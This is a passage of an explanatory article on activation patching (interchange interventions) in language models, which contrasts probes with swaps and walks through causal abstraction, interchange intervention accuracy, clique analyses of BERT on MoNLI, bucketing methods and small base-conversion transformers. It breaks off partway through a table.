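# Swapping activations to test whether a language model uses the information its representations carry

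## What it means to carry information and to use it, and how a swap tests the difference

In an interchange intervention, or swap for short, an experimenter runs a neural network on two inputs, copies part of its internal state from one run into the other, and observes the effect on the output. Researchers also call this activation patching. It is a technique from mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal computations produce its behaviour, and is used mostly on language models.

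A language model's internal state at a given word holds traces of much of the text before it, including text that is irrelevant to what should come next. Researchers can often find such a trace easily, but they need a swap to test whether it affects the output, because inspecting the state does not show this.

### Why a model's state holds so much of the text

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts one further token at a time. Most current models are transformers. A transformer keeps one vector, typically a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, at every token position, and it passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer adds something to each vector. The running total at a position is the residual stream. Leaving out some rescaling, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the update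 at layer ℓ as

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention(ℓ) + MLP(ℓ)

The MLP, or multi-layer perceptron, is a small network inside the layer that works on each position by itself. Attention is the part that moves information between positions. For a position t, an attention head computes a weight a(t,s) for every position s up to and including t, and adds to the residual stream at t the sum

Σ a(t,s) · V h(s), taken over all s ≤ t

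where V is a matrix fixed by training. The weights add up to one, and they come from a function, the softmax, whose values are always above zero. A token that has nothing to do with the matter in hand therefore still receives some weight. If the weight is 0.01, a hundredth of that token's transformed vector goes into the sum. Every layer has several such heads, and the next layer starts from vectors that are already mixtures.

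In a model that reads from left to right, the state at position t depends only on the tokens up to t, as *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) notes. For example, in the text "My train was late. The capital of Italy is", the state at the last word has to support the prediction "Rome". By the middle layers, that state will normally contain information about Italy and about capitals, along with some leftover information about the late train.

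In principle, a language model's state at the last token carries enough information to identify the whole prompt. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves that, under standard conditions, two different prompts almost surely give different states at the last token. The proof treats the state as a smooth (specifically, real-analytic) function of the model's parameters. This means that two prompts give the same last state either for all parameter values or only for a set of values with measure zero. The proof rules out the first case by constructing one set of parameters for which the states differ, with an attention head that makes the last position attend almost entirely to the first token where the prompts differ. Random initialisation avoids the measure-zero set with probability one, and gradient descent does not move the parameters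 into it.

The same group then looked for collisions in trained models. They compared the last-token states of 100,000 prompts, about five billion pairs, and found no collisions. In the first layer of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance between two states was 0.001, still a thousand times their threshold for a collision, and by the final layer it had grown to 0.62. They also reconstructed 100 prompts of 20 tokens each from the states of GPT-2 Small without an error, using the states at every position. The theorem implies that a prompt can in principle be recovered from the last state alone, but the proof gives no efficient method for doing so.

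### Carried, used and leaked information

An activation is the value that some internal part of the network takes on a particular input, such as the residual-stream vector at one layer and position. An activation carries a piece of information if some procedure can recover that information from it. The network uses the information if the information affects the output through the network's ordinary computation. The definition is limited to ordinary computation because an experimenter can also force the network into an off-distribution state, one that no normal input produces, and effects seen there may not reflect how the network usually works.

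Leaked information is information in a token's activation that comes from content irrelevant to what the token should mean there. For example, information about the late train has leaked into the activation at "is". Information counts as leaked because of its source, whether or not it has any effect. The later layers may multiply it by weights that cancel it, in which case the activation carries the information but the network does not use it. If the information instead slightly raises or lowers the probability of "Rome", the network uses it, even if the top answer stays the same.

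The result of Nikolaou and colleagues makes carrying information a very weak property. If the last state identifies the whole prompt, then it carries every fact about the prompt, down to the third letter of the second word. Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that when an attempt to read something out of a state fails, the information was still there. For the same reason, we learn little about this particular model from a successful attempt if the information could hardly have been absent. The information can still vary in how easily a simple procedure can extract it and in whether the rest of the network uses it.

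### What a probe can show

Researchers usually recover information from a model's activations with a probe. They freeze the model, collect its activations on many inputs, and label each input with some property, such as verb tense. They then train the probe, a small classifier or regression, to predict the label from the activation. If the probe does well on new inputs, the activation carries the property in a form the probe can extract.

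The first worry about probes was that a powerful classifier might learn the task on its own, so that its accuracy would owe little to the representation. In 2019 Hewitt and Liang proposed checking for this with a control task, in which every word type gets a random label, the same at each occurrence, and the probe is trained to predict it. The probe can solve this task only by memorising the labels. They defined selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real property minus its accuracy on the control task. Accuracy can miss large differences between the two tasks, however. Truong (2026), in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*, cites a case from Voita and Titov where accuracy was 97.5 per cent on the real task and 91.9 per cent on the control, while the description length, a measure of how much effort the probe needs to reach its accuracy,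 differed almost sixfold.

These repairs make it safer to say that the representation holds the property, but they don't show that the model uses it, since the researcher adds the probe and the model never runs it. Elazar and colleagues tested use directly in 2021. They removed a property from the representation by repeatedly projecting out the directions from which a linear classifier could read it, then measured how much the model's predictions worsened. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. According to Truong's summary, they concluded that probing performance did not correlate with a property's importance to the task. Belinkov's 2022 review collected the criticisms of probing, and *Beyond Decodability* (2026) lists them: probe scores are hard to compare across tasks, they can reflect the probe's design or quirks of the dataset, the researcher has to choose the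 properties beforehand, and the result is a correlation.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) found the gap between probe and behaviour in individual features. It split activations into features and intervened on them, ranking them once by how heavily a probe relied on them and once by how sensitive the model's output was to them. Many features that mattered to the probe reflected the model's behaviour but did not drive it. A smaller set influenced both the probe and the behaviour, so a probe's weights give some indication of which features the model might use, but they are a poor guide on their own.

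Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *pyvene*, compared a probe with a swap. They gave Pythia-6.9B, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, openings such as "John walked because" and "Sarah walked because", which the model continued with the right pronoun every time. At each layer and position they trained a linear probe to predict the pronoun's gender, and it reached 100 per cent accuracy almost everywhere. This fits the account of attention above, since the name comes first and every later position can take in information from it. They also tried to flip the pronoun by swapping the activation along a single learned direction, and this worked in far fewer places. The comparison has a weakness, since a place where one direction has no effect might still affect the pronoun through several directions together. Even so, the probe found gender in so many places that its results were useless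 for locating where the model uses it.

### The swap, step by step

A swap needs two inputs. The experimenter alters the base run (also called the recipient) by inserting activations from the source run (the donor). Suppose the base is "The capital of Spain is", the source is "The capital of Italy is", and the swap is made in the residual stream after layer 8, at the country's name.

1. Run the model on the source input.
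2. Store the activation at the chosen site, here the vector at "Italy" after layer 8.
3. Run the model on the base input up to the same site.
4. Overwrite the activation there with the stored one.
5. Let the remaining layers compute as usual, and read the output.

The model's weights stay as they were, and so do all other activations up to that layer. Only what lies downstream of the site can change. In symbols, a whole-state swap is simply

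h′ = h_source

where h′ is the new value at the chosen site in the base run. The experimenter can then compare the output with what the base run gave without interference.

A whole state carries a great many things at once, and often the claim under test concerns one of them. A subspace swap replaces only the part of the activation that lies along chosen directions:

h′ = h_base + P (h_source − h_base)

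Here P is the matrix that projects onto those directions, so multiplying the difference between the two states by P keeps only the part that lies along them. The formula reduces to the whole-state swap when P is the identity matrix and leaves the base state unchanged when P is zero.

The formula follows from a definition in *Causal Abstraction for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025). Under that definition, we change to new coordinates, swap some of them, and change back. If the change of coordinates is a rotation R and the matrix D selects the coordinates to swap, the result is the expression above with P = RᵀDR.

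The 2023 preprint of *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues) gives an example of why swapping individual numbers in the vector can fail where swapping along rotated directions works. A tiny network receives two bits, x₁ and x₂, and should output 1 only if both are 1. It stores them in two neurons along axes tilted by 20 degrees, so each neuron holds a blend of both bits. The readout undoes the tilt, adds the two values and checks whether the sum is exactly 2. Suppose the base input is (0, 1), the source input is (1, 1), and the experimenter wants to transfer the first bit. Swapping only the first neuron gives decoded values of about 0.88 and 1.32, which sum to 2.20, so the output stays at 0. The experimenter would wrongly conclude that the first bit does not matter. Swapping along the tilted direction that represents x₁ gives exactly (1, 1), and the output becomes 1. In a trained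 model nobody knows the tilt beforehand, so some methods learn the directions from data.

### Two values and two networks

A small example that can be worked by hand shows what a swap can distinguish. Suppose a state holds two numbers. The first is how many books somebody bought, which is relevant to the question, and the second is how many stops the bus made on the way to the shop, which is irrelevant. The base state is (1, 5). The network multiplies each number by its readout weight and adds the results.

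Network A has readout weights (2, 0), so its output on the base is 2 × 1 + 0 × 5 = 2. Network B has weights (2, 0.5), so its output is 2 × 1 + 0.5 × 5 = 4.5. Because the states are the same in both networks, a probe for the number of stops would recover the 5 perfectly in either one, but it would not show that only B's output depends on that number.

The table gives the output after a whole-state swap from three different sources.

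| State after the swap | Network A, weights (2, 0) | Network B, weights (2, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 5), the base itself | 2 | 4.5 |
| (1, 9), only the irrelevant value differs | 2 | 6.5 |
| (3, 5), only the relevant value differs | 6 | 8.5 |
| (3, 9), both differ | 6 | 10.5 |

The source (1, 9) is a control source, meaning a run chosen so that the swap should have no effect if the claim is right. The swap has no effect in network A, which does not use the number of stops even though its state carries it. In network B, the swap moves the output from 4.5 to 6.5, so the network uses leaked information.

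With the source (3, 9), the swap can't show whether a network uses the bus stops, because the source differs from the base in both values. Both networks' outputs rise to exactly what each would give if run on the source alone, so the output follows the source in both cases. The sizes of the changes don't help someone who has only one network and doesn't know its weights, either. A third network, with weights (3, 0) and an added constant of 1.5, gives 4.5 on the base and 10.5 after the swap, the same as network B, yet it ignores the bus stops.

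The source (3, 9) can still distinguish A from B if the experimenter swaps only a subspace and chooses the right direction. Swapping only the first coordinate gives (1, 5) + (2, 0) = (3, 5), which raises the output by 4 in both A and B. Swapping only the second gives (1, 9), for which A and B produce different outputs. A source that differs in only one respect also distinguishes them, without any assumption about directions, and (1, 9) is then a state the network actually produces on some input.

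Changing the number of stops in the text and watching the answer would also expose network B's use of this irrelevant number, and it is an easier experiment. But it would not show where in the network the number enters, because the number might reach the output by a path that doesn't involve the state under study. A swap changes the activations at only one site, so any effect on the answer can be attributed to that site.

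A swap can also change a network's output without changing a decision based on it. Suppose network B feeds a yes-or-no decision, which is "yes" if the total exceeds 4. The totals 4.5 and 6.5 both give "yes", so a researcher who records only the decision sees no effect of the swap. Recording the total itself reveals the leak. In a language model, the equivalent is to record the score or probability of each candidate token.

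### A small model as the standard of comparison

Causal abstraction makes precise the informal requirement that the output should follow the relevant value. The researcher first proposes a high-level model of what the network computes, which is a small causal model with named variables. The researcher then swaps the value of a variable in that model, makes the matching swap on the activation that is thought to represent the variable in the network, and compares the results. If the results agree for all the interventions in question, the high-level model is a causal abstraction of the network.

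The Stanford AI Lab illustrates this with a network that adds three numbers. The proposed high-level model of the network adds the first two numbers to get an intermediate value S1, holds the third separately, and then adds it to S1. The base input [1, 3, 5] gives S1 = 4 and the answer 9, and the source input [4, 5, 6] gives S1 = 9 and the answer 15. Putting the source's S1 into the base run of the high-level model gives 9 + 5 = 14. This is the counterfactual target, the output that the high-level model predicts after the swap, and calculating it doesn't require looking inside the network.

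The experimenter then makes the corresponding swap in the network, on the hidden unit that is supposed to hold S1. An output of 14 supports the proposal, 9 means the swap had no effect, and 15 means the swap transferred the source's whole answer. Other outputs suggest that the unit holds something else. For example, if it held only the third number, the output would be 1 + 3 + 6 = 10.

A single pair of inputs can still be misleading. The swap would give 12 if the unit held only the first number (4 + 3 + 5), but also if it held the sum of the last two (1 + 5 + 6). The test therefore requires agreement over many pairs.

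In trained networks the agreement is seldom perfect, and researchers report how often it holds. Interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA, is the share of swaps after which the network gives the counterfactual target. Over N swaps,

IIA = (1/N) Σ 1[ network output after swap i = high-level output after swap i ]

where the bracket counts 1 if the two outputs agree and 0 if they do not. If base and source are always the same input, the swap changes nothing and IIA becomes ordinary accuracy. The two can come apart in the other cases. The Stanford AI Lab points out that a network can solve its task perfectly and still score low on IIA for a given high-level model, because it has found another way to the right answers.

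An IIA figure means little unless we know what a useless swap would score. *Causal Abstraction for Mechanistic Interpretability* has an example that lets us compute this. The input is two pairs of shapes, each shape a triangle, a square or a pentagon. The answer is "true" if both pairs match or both fail to match, and "false" otherwise. The high-level model has a variable for each pair, recording whether its two shapes are equal. Suppose that a researcher believes some activation holds the variable for the first pair, but the activation does nothing, and that the shapes are drawn at random. The counterfactual target is the same as the base's own answer exactly when the first pairs of base and source both match or both fail to match. Each pair matches with probability 1/3, so this happens with probability (1/3)² + (2/3)² = 5/9. Swapping the useless activation would therefore give an IIA of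 about 56 per cent. A swap that always copied the source's answer would score the same, by the same arithmetic.

The remedy is to choose base and source inputs for which transferring the variable should give a different answer from either input alone. For example, suppose the base has a matching first pair and a non-matching second pair, and the source has the reverse. The correct answer for each is "false". Transferring the first variable from the source to the base gives two non-matching pairs, so the target answer is "true". If the swapped site had no effect, or if the swap copied everything from the source, the answer would still be "false".

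### Designing a swap that can fail

The two-value example and the adder lead to the same basic design, in which the experimenter varies the intended meaning and the unrelated content separately and writes down beforehand what each hypothesis predicts for every kind of source. For the state at the final "is" in "My train was late. The capital of Spain is", one source would keep Spain and replace the train with cold soup. If the model ignores the opening sentence, the answer and its probability should not change. Another source would keep the train and replace Spain with Italy, which should change the answer. Truong summarises a similar requirement from 2021 work by Ravfogel and colleagues, that a good intervention alters one intended factor, leaves the rest as intact as possible, and produces a change in the predicted direction.

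Predicting only that the answer should change is still too loose, because the output can change in at least three ways. It can follow the intended variable, as when the adder gives 14, copy the source's answer, 15, or become something that neither run nor the high-level model accounts for. The third result shows little more than that the network depended on the site somehow. Deletion tests always have this problem because there is usually no particular wrong answer to expect after a deletion, whereas a swap provides one. Barez and colleagues include the swap in their protocol for causal claims as a test of whether the output follows the intervention. The protocol also includes deletion tests, whose results they compare with those for random components of the same size.

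Whether a swap can show that the output follows a variable, rather than just copying the source's answer, depends on where the swap takes place. At the last layer and last position, the model predicts the next token from the residual stream alone, so swapping the whole state always reproduces the source's prediction, whatever the state represents. The same happens in the two-value example, where the output depends only on the swapped state. The adder avoids this problem because the third number reaches the output by a separate route, so the result combines information from the source and the base.

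Wu and colleagues give a language-model example with this structure. The base is "The capital of Spain is". At layer 3 of GPT-2, they replaced two of its states with the state at "language" from one source, "The language of Spain is", and the state at "Italy" from another, "The capital of Italy is". The correct next word is "Madrid" for the base, and "Spanish" and "Rome" for the sources. After the double swap, "Italian" was among the model's five most likely next words, though it is not the correct answer to any of the three inputs. This demonstration covers only one sentence, and a place in the top five would not count as a success under IIA, which is based on the answer the model actually gives. But "Italian" was the specific answer predicted, and the model could not have produced it by copying the answer to either source.

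The plan should also specify which output to measure, because the same state can be decisive for one output and nearly irrelevant to another. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) studies models that reason in writing before they answer. In one test, the experimenters swapped whole states at layer 20 of Qwen3.5-4B partway through this reasoning. The swap strongly controlled which candidate answer the model mentioned next, but the final answer changed in only 0.5 per cent of the swapped cases, against 0.3 per cent without any intervention. The experimenters labelled this test exploratory, and they had reason to be cautious because their main experiment had failed its own check. That experiment pushed states along a direction taken from a probe, and the check, fixed in advance, was whether the push could change an answer where it plainly should. It changed none of 400, so they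 declared the experiment uninterpretable and drew no conclusion from it in either direction.

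## Word relations in BERT: swapping between sentences about different things

*Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment* (Geiger, Richardson and Potts, 2020) was the first paper to use swaps of this kind to test a proposed algorithm. It tests whether BERT, a transformer that Google released in 2018, represents the relation between two words, for example that pugs are a kind of dog, separately from the sentence around them. If it does, copying one vector from a sentence about dogs into a sentence about children holding plants should carry that relation over. BERT is small by current standards, and later work revised the account of what such a vector holds, but a method published in 2026 builds on the paper's way of sorting successful swaps from failed ones.

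### The task and the proposed algorithm

In natural language inference, a model takes two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and predicts whether the premise makes the hypothesis true. "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" entails "A man is talking to someone in a car". If the car sentence is the premise, the taxi sentence does not follow from it, and the correct label is "neutral".

Geiger, Richardson and Potts built MoNLI, a dataset of 2,678 such examples. The two sentences in each example differ by a single noun, and one of the nouns is more general than the other. Every pair appears in both orders, so exactly half the examples have the label "entailment".

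Negation reverses the direction of entailment. "The three children are not holding plants" entails "The three children are not holding flowers", because flowers are plants. Without the "not", the entailment runs from flowers to plants. The word "not" appears in 1,202 of the 2,678 examples.

A short algorithm solves the whole dataset:

1. Compare the two nouns. Call the relation "forward" if the premise has the more specific noun and "reverse" if it has the more general one.
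2. If the sentences contain "not", flip the relation.
3. Answer "entailment" if the result is forward and "neutral" if it is reverse.

BERT did not follow this algorithm at first. After training on SNLI, a large general collection of inference examples, it was right on 94.4 per cent of the MoNLI examples without "not" but only 2.2 per cent of those with it, so it was treating negated sentences as if the "not" were missing. After further training on some of the negated examples, it reached 90 per cent on the rest, whose nouns had not appeared under negation in training. That suggests it had learned a general rule, but a model could produce the right answers without representing the word relation as a separate quantity.

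The experimenters considered 36 places in the network: the vectors at each of 12 layers above the premise's noun, the hypothesis's noun, and a marker token at the start of the input, which BERT's classifier uses to make its final decision. A small linear probe could recover the word relation at 34 of these places and the final answer at 32, so probing did little to show whether BERT uses the relation.

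### Moving a relation between sentences

The experimenters swapped the vector at one place between two MoNLI examples. If the vector holds the word relation, BERT should answer as if the base sentences had the source's relation but kept their own "not" or lack of one. The subject matter of either example, including the children and the plants, should make no difference.

The base here is the plants-and-flowers example. Its relation is reverse, it contains "not", and its answer is "entailment". The table gives the prediction for each of four possible sources.

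| Source nouns, premise then hypothesis | "not" in the source | Source's own answer | Predicted answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| pugs, dogs | no | entailment | neutral |
| pugs, dogs | yes | neutral | neutral |
| trees, elms | no | neutral | entailment |
| trees, elms | yes | entailment | entailment |

The first row is the most informative because the prediction differs from both the base's own answer and the source's. In the two rows where the source also contains "not", the prediction matches the source's answer, so those swaps can't show whether the vector holds the relation or the answer.

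### Subsets on which every swap worked

Running every possible swap at all 36 places would have taken almost 300 million swaps, so the experimenters ran a random sample at each place. They then chose the place where successes clustered most, the vector above the hypothesis's noun at layer 3, and ran about 7 million swaps there, one for every ordered pair of examples.

They recorded the results as a graph in which each example is a point, and a line joins two examples if swapping in either direction gives the answer the algorithm predicts. In a clique, which is a set of points that are all joined to each other, the algorithm predicts the result of every swap. In the terms of causal abstraction, the algorithm then exactly describes the vector's role, but only for the examples in the clique.

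No practical method is guaranteed to find the largest clique in a graph this size, so the experimenters used a greedy procedure that discards poorly connected examples until only a clique remains. It found separate cliques of 98, 63, 47 and 37 examples, a total of 245, or 9 per cent of MoNLI. The largest clique accounts for 9,506 swaps between different examples, all with the predicted result.

"Partially embed" in the paper's title means that BERT behaves as the algorithm requires on some subsets of the data. The result doesn't show what BERT does on the rest. Geiger and colleagues give several reasons why the true subsets might be larger: they fully tested only one place, BERT might keep the relation in different places for different inputs, swapping whole vectors might be too coarse, and the greedy search could have missed bigger cliques.

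Clique size can also overstate a vector's effect. As in the earlier example with pairs of shapes, swapping a vector that has no effect would still give the predicted answer whenever the two inputs have the same word relation. Half of MoNLI's examples have the forward relation and half the reverse, so such a vector would produce two cliques of 1,339 examples each, more than ten times the size of the largest one found. The experimenters therefore accepted only cliques that contained both relations, because some swaps in such a clique have to change the answer.

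They also compared their cliques with chance. If each line in the graph were present with probability one half, the expected number of cliques of size k would be

C(2678, k) × 2^(−k(k−1)/2)

where C(2678, k) is the number of ways to choose k examples. For cliques of more than 20 examples the expected number is below 10⁻⁸, so luck cannot explain a clique of 98.

Besides random output, another alternative is that the vector held BERT's finished answer. Such a vector would pass the test whenever base and source both contained "not" or both lacked it. It would produce cliques of 1,202 and 1,476 examples, each containing both relations. Only a clique that mixes sentences with and without "not" can rule this out, and the rule for accepting cliques did not require such a mixture. This is a real concern because the probes had recovered the final answer from the same place chosen for the swaps.

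The largest clique also covers a narrow vocabulary, with only 13 of the 69 more specific nouns in MoNLI. Geiger and colleagues took this as a sign that the clique reflects a coherent area of meaning rather than a random sample. It also means that their evidence that the relation can be swapped freely between sentences is limited to that area.

### A relation, or two words side by side

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) returned to MoNLI in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns by gradient descent which directions within a vector to swap, and applied it to the marker token of another BERT model trained on MoNLI. At layer 9 they found one set of directions for the word relation and another for negation, and swaps along them gave the predicted answer every time. However, they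 measured this on the same data they had used for the search, and the search had considerable freedom to find directions that work.

Geiger and colleagues then split the relation's directions further, to see whether one part held the identity of the premise's noun. If so, when the base nouns are "plants" and "flowers" and the source's premise noun is "roses", swapping that part alone should leave the base with "roses" and "flowers", which turns a reverse relation into a forward one. Swaps of this type succeeded in 97 to 98 per cent of cases. They concluded that the apparent relation was a "data structure" holding two word identities, from which later layers could work out the relation.

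A swap that moves both nouns' identities together can't show whether a vector encodes the relation between them or only the nouns, because the nouns determine the relation. The whole-vector swaps of 2020 have the same ambiguity, although they were made at a different layer and token. They could have succeeded even if the vector held only "pugs" and "dogs" and didn't encode entailment itself.

The same experimenters got the opposite result when they applied the splitting test to a small network that judges whether two pairs of objects are alike, meaning that both pairs match or neither does. DAS again found directions for whether the first pair matched, but the network had represented this relation without keeping the identities of the objects, since attempts to find the first object's identity within those directions scored 50 to 51 per cent, which is chance.

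### Larger phrases, and a comparison with probes

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021), which came between these two studies, applied the clique method to more complicated sentences. A typical example pairs the premise "every baker eats no bread" with the hypothesis "no angry baker eats no bread", and the correct label is "contradiction". All the sentences follow one template with slots for quantifiers, adjectives, nouns, a negation, an adverb and a verb. Empty slots hold a placeholder, so that each word lines up with its counterpart in the other sentence.

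The proposed algorithm works up a tree, finding the relation between each pair of aligned words, combining these into relations between phrases, and ending with the relation between the whole sentences. The experimenters tested one variable of this tree at a time. For each, they took 1,000 examples that the network had answered correctly, ran swaps on all one million ordered pairs at dozens of candidate places, and looked for the largest clique.

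The largest clique, with 383 examples, was for the relation between the two object noun phrases, such as "odd idea" and "idea". It was found at layer 4, above the adjective of the premise's object. For the tree's other variables, the largest cliques held between 55 and 214 examples. The same analysis of an LSTM, an older type of network that had not learned the task, found no clique of more than 25 examples. The LSTM got only 46 per cent of the test examples right, against BERT's 88 per cent. BERT therefore showed much more of the proposed structure than the LSTM did.

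Two details weaken the evidence from the clique of 383 examples. First, a clique needed to contain at least one pair of examples for which the swap should change the answer. This rules out a vector that has no effect, but most of the swaps in a large clique could still be ones that should leave the answer unchanged. Second, the experimenters tested similar accounts in which the variable depended on one more word, or on one or two fewer. These all gave smaller cliques, often much smaller, but adding the premise's subject noun gave 372. A difference of 11 examples in 1,000 is weak evidence for preferring one account to the other.

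For the object noun phrases, a probe could read the relation at nearly all the places examined, and subtracting its score on a control task made no qualitative difference. Swaps had the predicted effect at only a few of those places, and Geiger and colleagues concluded that swaps were "far more discriminating than probes". The size of the gap varied between variables. According to the supplement to *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, probe and swap results showed similar trends for single nouns, adjectives, adverbs and verbs. Probes for these words were accurate almost everywhere, but their scores were well above those on the control task only in the last few layers.

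The paper also gives a hand-built example in which probes support the wrong algorithm. A network receives three numbers, and its hidden units hold the sum of the first two, the sum of all three, and the third alone. Probes would find both values needed for an algorithm that adds the first two numbers and then the third, but the output depends only on the unit that already holds the full sum.

### What an average leaves out

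Cliques are a strict standard, since one failed swap is enough to exclude an example. Most later work has instead reported IIA, which averages over all swaps. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, asked what an IIA of 70 per cent would mean. The account might be mostly right, or it might misdescribe the network but happen to give the right prediction for many pairs.

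They let different accounts cover different inputs. In one test, they trained GPT-2 Small to evaluate 64 short logical expressions. They then assigned as many inputs as possible to accounts that made a claim about the network's inner steps, and left the rest unexplained. When they required perfect agreement with the swaps, no single account covered more than half of the inputs. One combination of two accounts covered 75 per cent, and another covered 88 per cent. The tasks are small, but the results show that a middling average can come from two accounts that are each accurate for a different part of the data.

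Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, turned this into a general procedure by returning to the graph approach of 2020. They keep only the inputs that the model answers correctly and choose a place and a variable to test. Then they run swaps between all pairs and join two inputs if the swap works in both directions. They look for a group in which at least 98 per cent of the pairs are joined, rather than a perfect clique, so that a few failures don't break it up. They call such a group a bucket. Finally, they train a classifier to predict which bucket a new input belongs to. The classifier matters because the procedure selects a bucket's inputs for their successful swaps, so high accuracy among them proves little unless the boundary also holds for inputs outside the sample.

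One of their tests has a known right answer. They trained GPT-2 Small to compute

answer = (A and B) or C

where A, B and C each record whether two particular tokens in the input match or differ, and each is true half the time. They deliberately started with a crude hypothesis, that some place in the network holds the finished answer. At one place in layer 7, swaps agreed with it 78 per cent of the time.

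We can work out what this number conceals. Suppose that the place holds only C. After a swap, the network combines the base's "A and B" with the source's C, whereas the hypothesis predicts the source's full answer. The two differ only when the source's C is false and "A and B" is true for exactly one of the two inputs. Since "A and B" is true a quarter of the time, the probability of this is

1/2 × (2 × 1/4 × 3/4) = 3/16

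A place that holds only C, and holds it perfectly, would therefore give an IIA of 13/16, or about 81 per cent, even though the hypothesis is false. A place with no effect on the output would give about 53 per cent. The measured 78 per cent is close to what we would expect from a clean representation of a different variable, though it could be mistaken for a slightly noisy success.

The buckets showed this without anyone having to guess it. "A and B" was always false in one bucket, so the answer there was C, and always true in the other. Li and colleagues added "A and B" to their hypothesis as a separate variable and repeated the procedure on it, and the next set of buckets divided on A. They had recovered the order of the computation, working backwards from the output. The model's behaviour alone could not have shown whether it was computing "(A and B) or C" or "(A or C) and (B or C)", because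 the two formulas give the same answer on every input.

One of the larger models tested, Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, read ten statements about who fills which container and then answered a question about one of them. The hypothesis was that the model uses the statement's position in the list to find the answer. Only 24 per cent of input pairs were interchangeable, but this overall figure hides where the hypothesis worked. It held when the question concerned one of the first three statements or the last, and failed for those in between. A classifier given only the statement's position selected inputs on which swaps succeeded 90 per cent of the time. With features extracted from the model's activations, this rose to 98 per cent.

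High accuracy within a bucket is less impressive in their third case, where they looked in Llama-3.1-8B for directions that hold the language spoken in a city. Swaps gave the right language only 14.3 per cent of the time, but the procedure found a bucket of English-speaking cities and another of Spanish-speaking ones, each with an IIA of about 98 per cent. Li and colleagues interpret this as a representation that keeps a few coarse language clusters and loses finer distinctions. But a swap between two English-speaking cities should leave the answer unchanged, so directions that have no effect on the answer would score just as well in that bucket. The 2020 experimenters guarded against this by requiring every clique to contain swaps that change the answer, but the 2026 definition of a bucket doesn't include this condition.

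## Digits in another base: quantities a transformer represents but does not send to its answer

The swaps in BERT could not show whether a vector held a relation or just two nouns, because the nouns determine the relation. This kind of question is easier to answer in arithmetic, where an experimenter can change one input, keep the others fixed, and calculate what every proposed intermediate step would become. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, did this with small transformers that convert numbers into other bases. Probes could read the steps of the textbook method at one token, but the answers did not depend on those steps being represented there.

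### The sum and its intermediate steps

The network receives a number N from 0 to 999, a base B from 2 to 30, and a digit position D, counted from zero at the right. It must give the digit at that position when N is written in base B. For the prompt "N 255 B 16 D 1 O" the answer is 15, which the network writes as two decimal characters. (In this section B always means the number base, and "base run" still means the run that the experimenter alters.)

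The textbook formula is

digit = ⌊N / B^D⌋ mod B

where the brackets mean rounding down and "mod B" means the remainder after dividing by B. For N = 255 and B = 16 the steps are:

| D | B^D | N / B^D | Rounded down | Remainder after dividing by 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 255 | 255 | 15 |
| 1 | 16 | 15.94 | 15 | 15 |
| 2 | 256 | 0.996 | 0 | 0 |

So 255 has two digits in base 16, both worth 15, and position 2 is empty. A network following the formula would need the power B^D, the exact quotient and the rounded quotient as intermediate quantities.

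Darade and Thorat trained three ten-layer transformers, each from a different random start. The researchers set aside some numbers and some bases and never paired the two groups in training. On those pairs, the networks gave the exact answer 99.83 per cent of the time.

In the tests, the inputs came in the order N, B, D. Because the network reads from left to right, the token for D's digit (the D token from here on) is the first place where all three inputs are available, so it is the natural place to look for a quotient. Only the two output positions come after it, at the marker "O" and at the first answer digit.

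### What the probes found

At the D token, linear probes recovered B^D with an R² of 1.00 and the quotients with an R² of 0.96. R² is the share of a quantity's variance that the probe explains, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. A linear regression on N, B and D explained much less of the variance, which means the network had already combined the inputs nonlinearly by that token.

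These scores are easier to reach than they look. The probe data for each network contained at most ten bases, and the experimenters shuffled the examples before splitting them into fitting and test sets, so the same pairs of B and D appeared in both. To predict B^D, a probe only had to tell a few dozen pairs apart, using a state of 384 numbers. The quotients vary mostly because they equal N when D is 0 and are usually far smaller otherwise. For B = 16, a rule that does no division and just gives N when D is 0 and zero otherwise would have an R² above 0.99 over the task's full range of numbers.

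Darade and Thorat also fitted the same probes to the networks before training, when the weights were random. Some of the intermediate quantities were already highly decodable, and training changed R² by between −0.08 and +0.75, depending on the quantity, token and layer. Quantities can be decodable from a random network because it still mixes the tokens and applies nonlinear functions to the mixtures, which produces many combinations that a regression can use. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends this comparison with an untrained network as a routine check, and reports that a probe on a BERT with random weights classified the sentiment of film reviews better than chance. In the base-digit networks, the comparison shows that part of the decodability came from the architecture and the data, but it can't show whether the trained networks used the part that training added.

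### Sources that differ in one input

To test whether the model uses the information it represents, the experimenters replaced what the output positions read from the D token. In attention, the reading position computes a query, and the position being read supplies a key and a value. Matching the query with the key gives a weight, which multiplies the value vector. Everything that passes directly from the D token to an output position therefore depends on the D token's keys and values.

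At every layer, the D token's key and value from the source run replaced those of the base run, but only where an output position attended to the D token. The network then generated both answer digits. The D token's own state, the other tokens and the output positions' queries all came from the base prompt. (Darade and Thorat's own terms run the other way: they call the altered run the "source" and the other one the "donor".)

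The network had answered every base prompt correctly. Each base prompt had three source prompts, one differing from it only in N, one only in B and one only in D, and each source had a different correct answer from the base. Suppose the base prompt is N = 255, B = 16, D = 1, with the answer 15. The table gives the expected result under four hypotheses about what the output positions take from the D token, assuming they get anything else they need from the base prompt.

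| What the output positions take from the D token | Source with N = 100 (own answer 06) | Source with B = 10 (own answer 05) | Source with D = 2 (own answer 00) |
|---|---|---|---|
| D alone | 15 | 15 | 00 |
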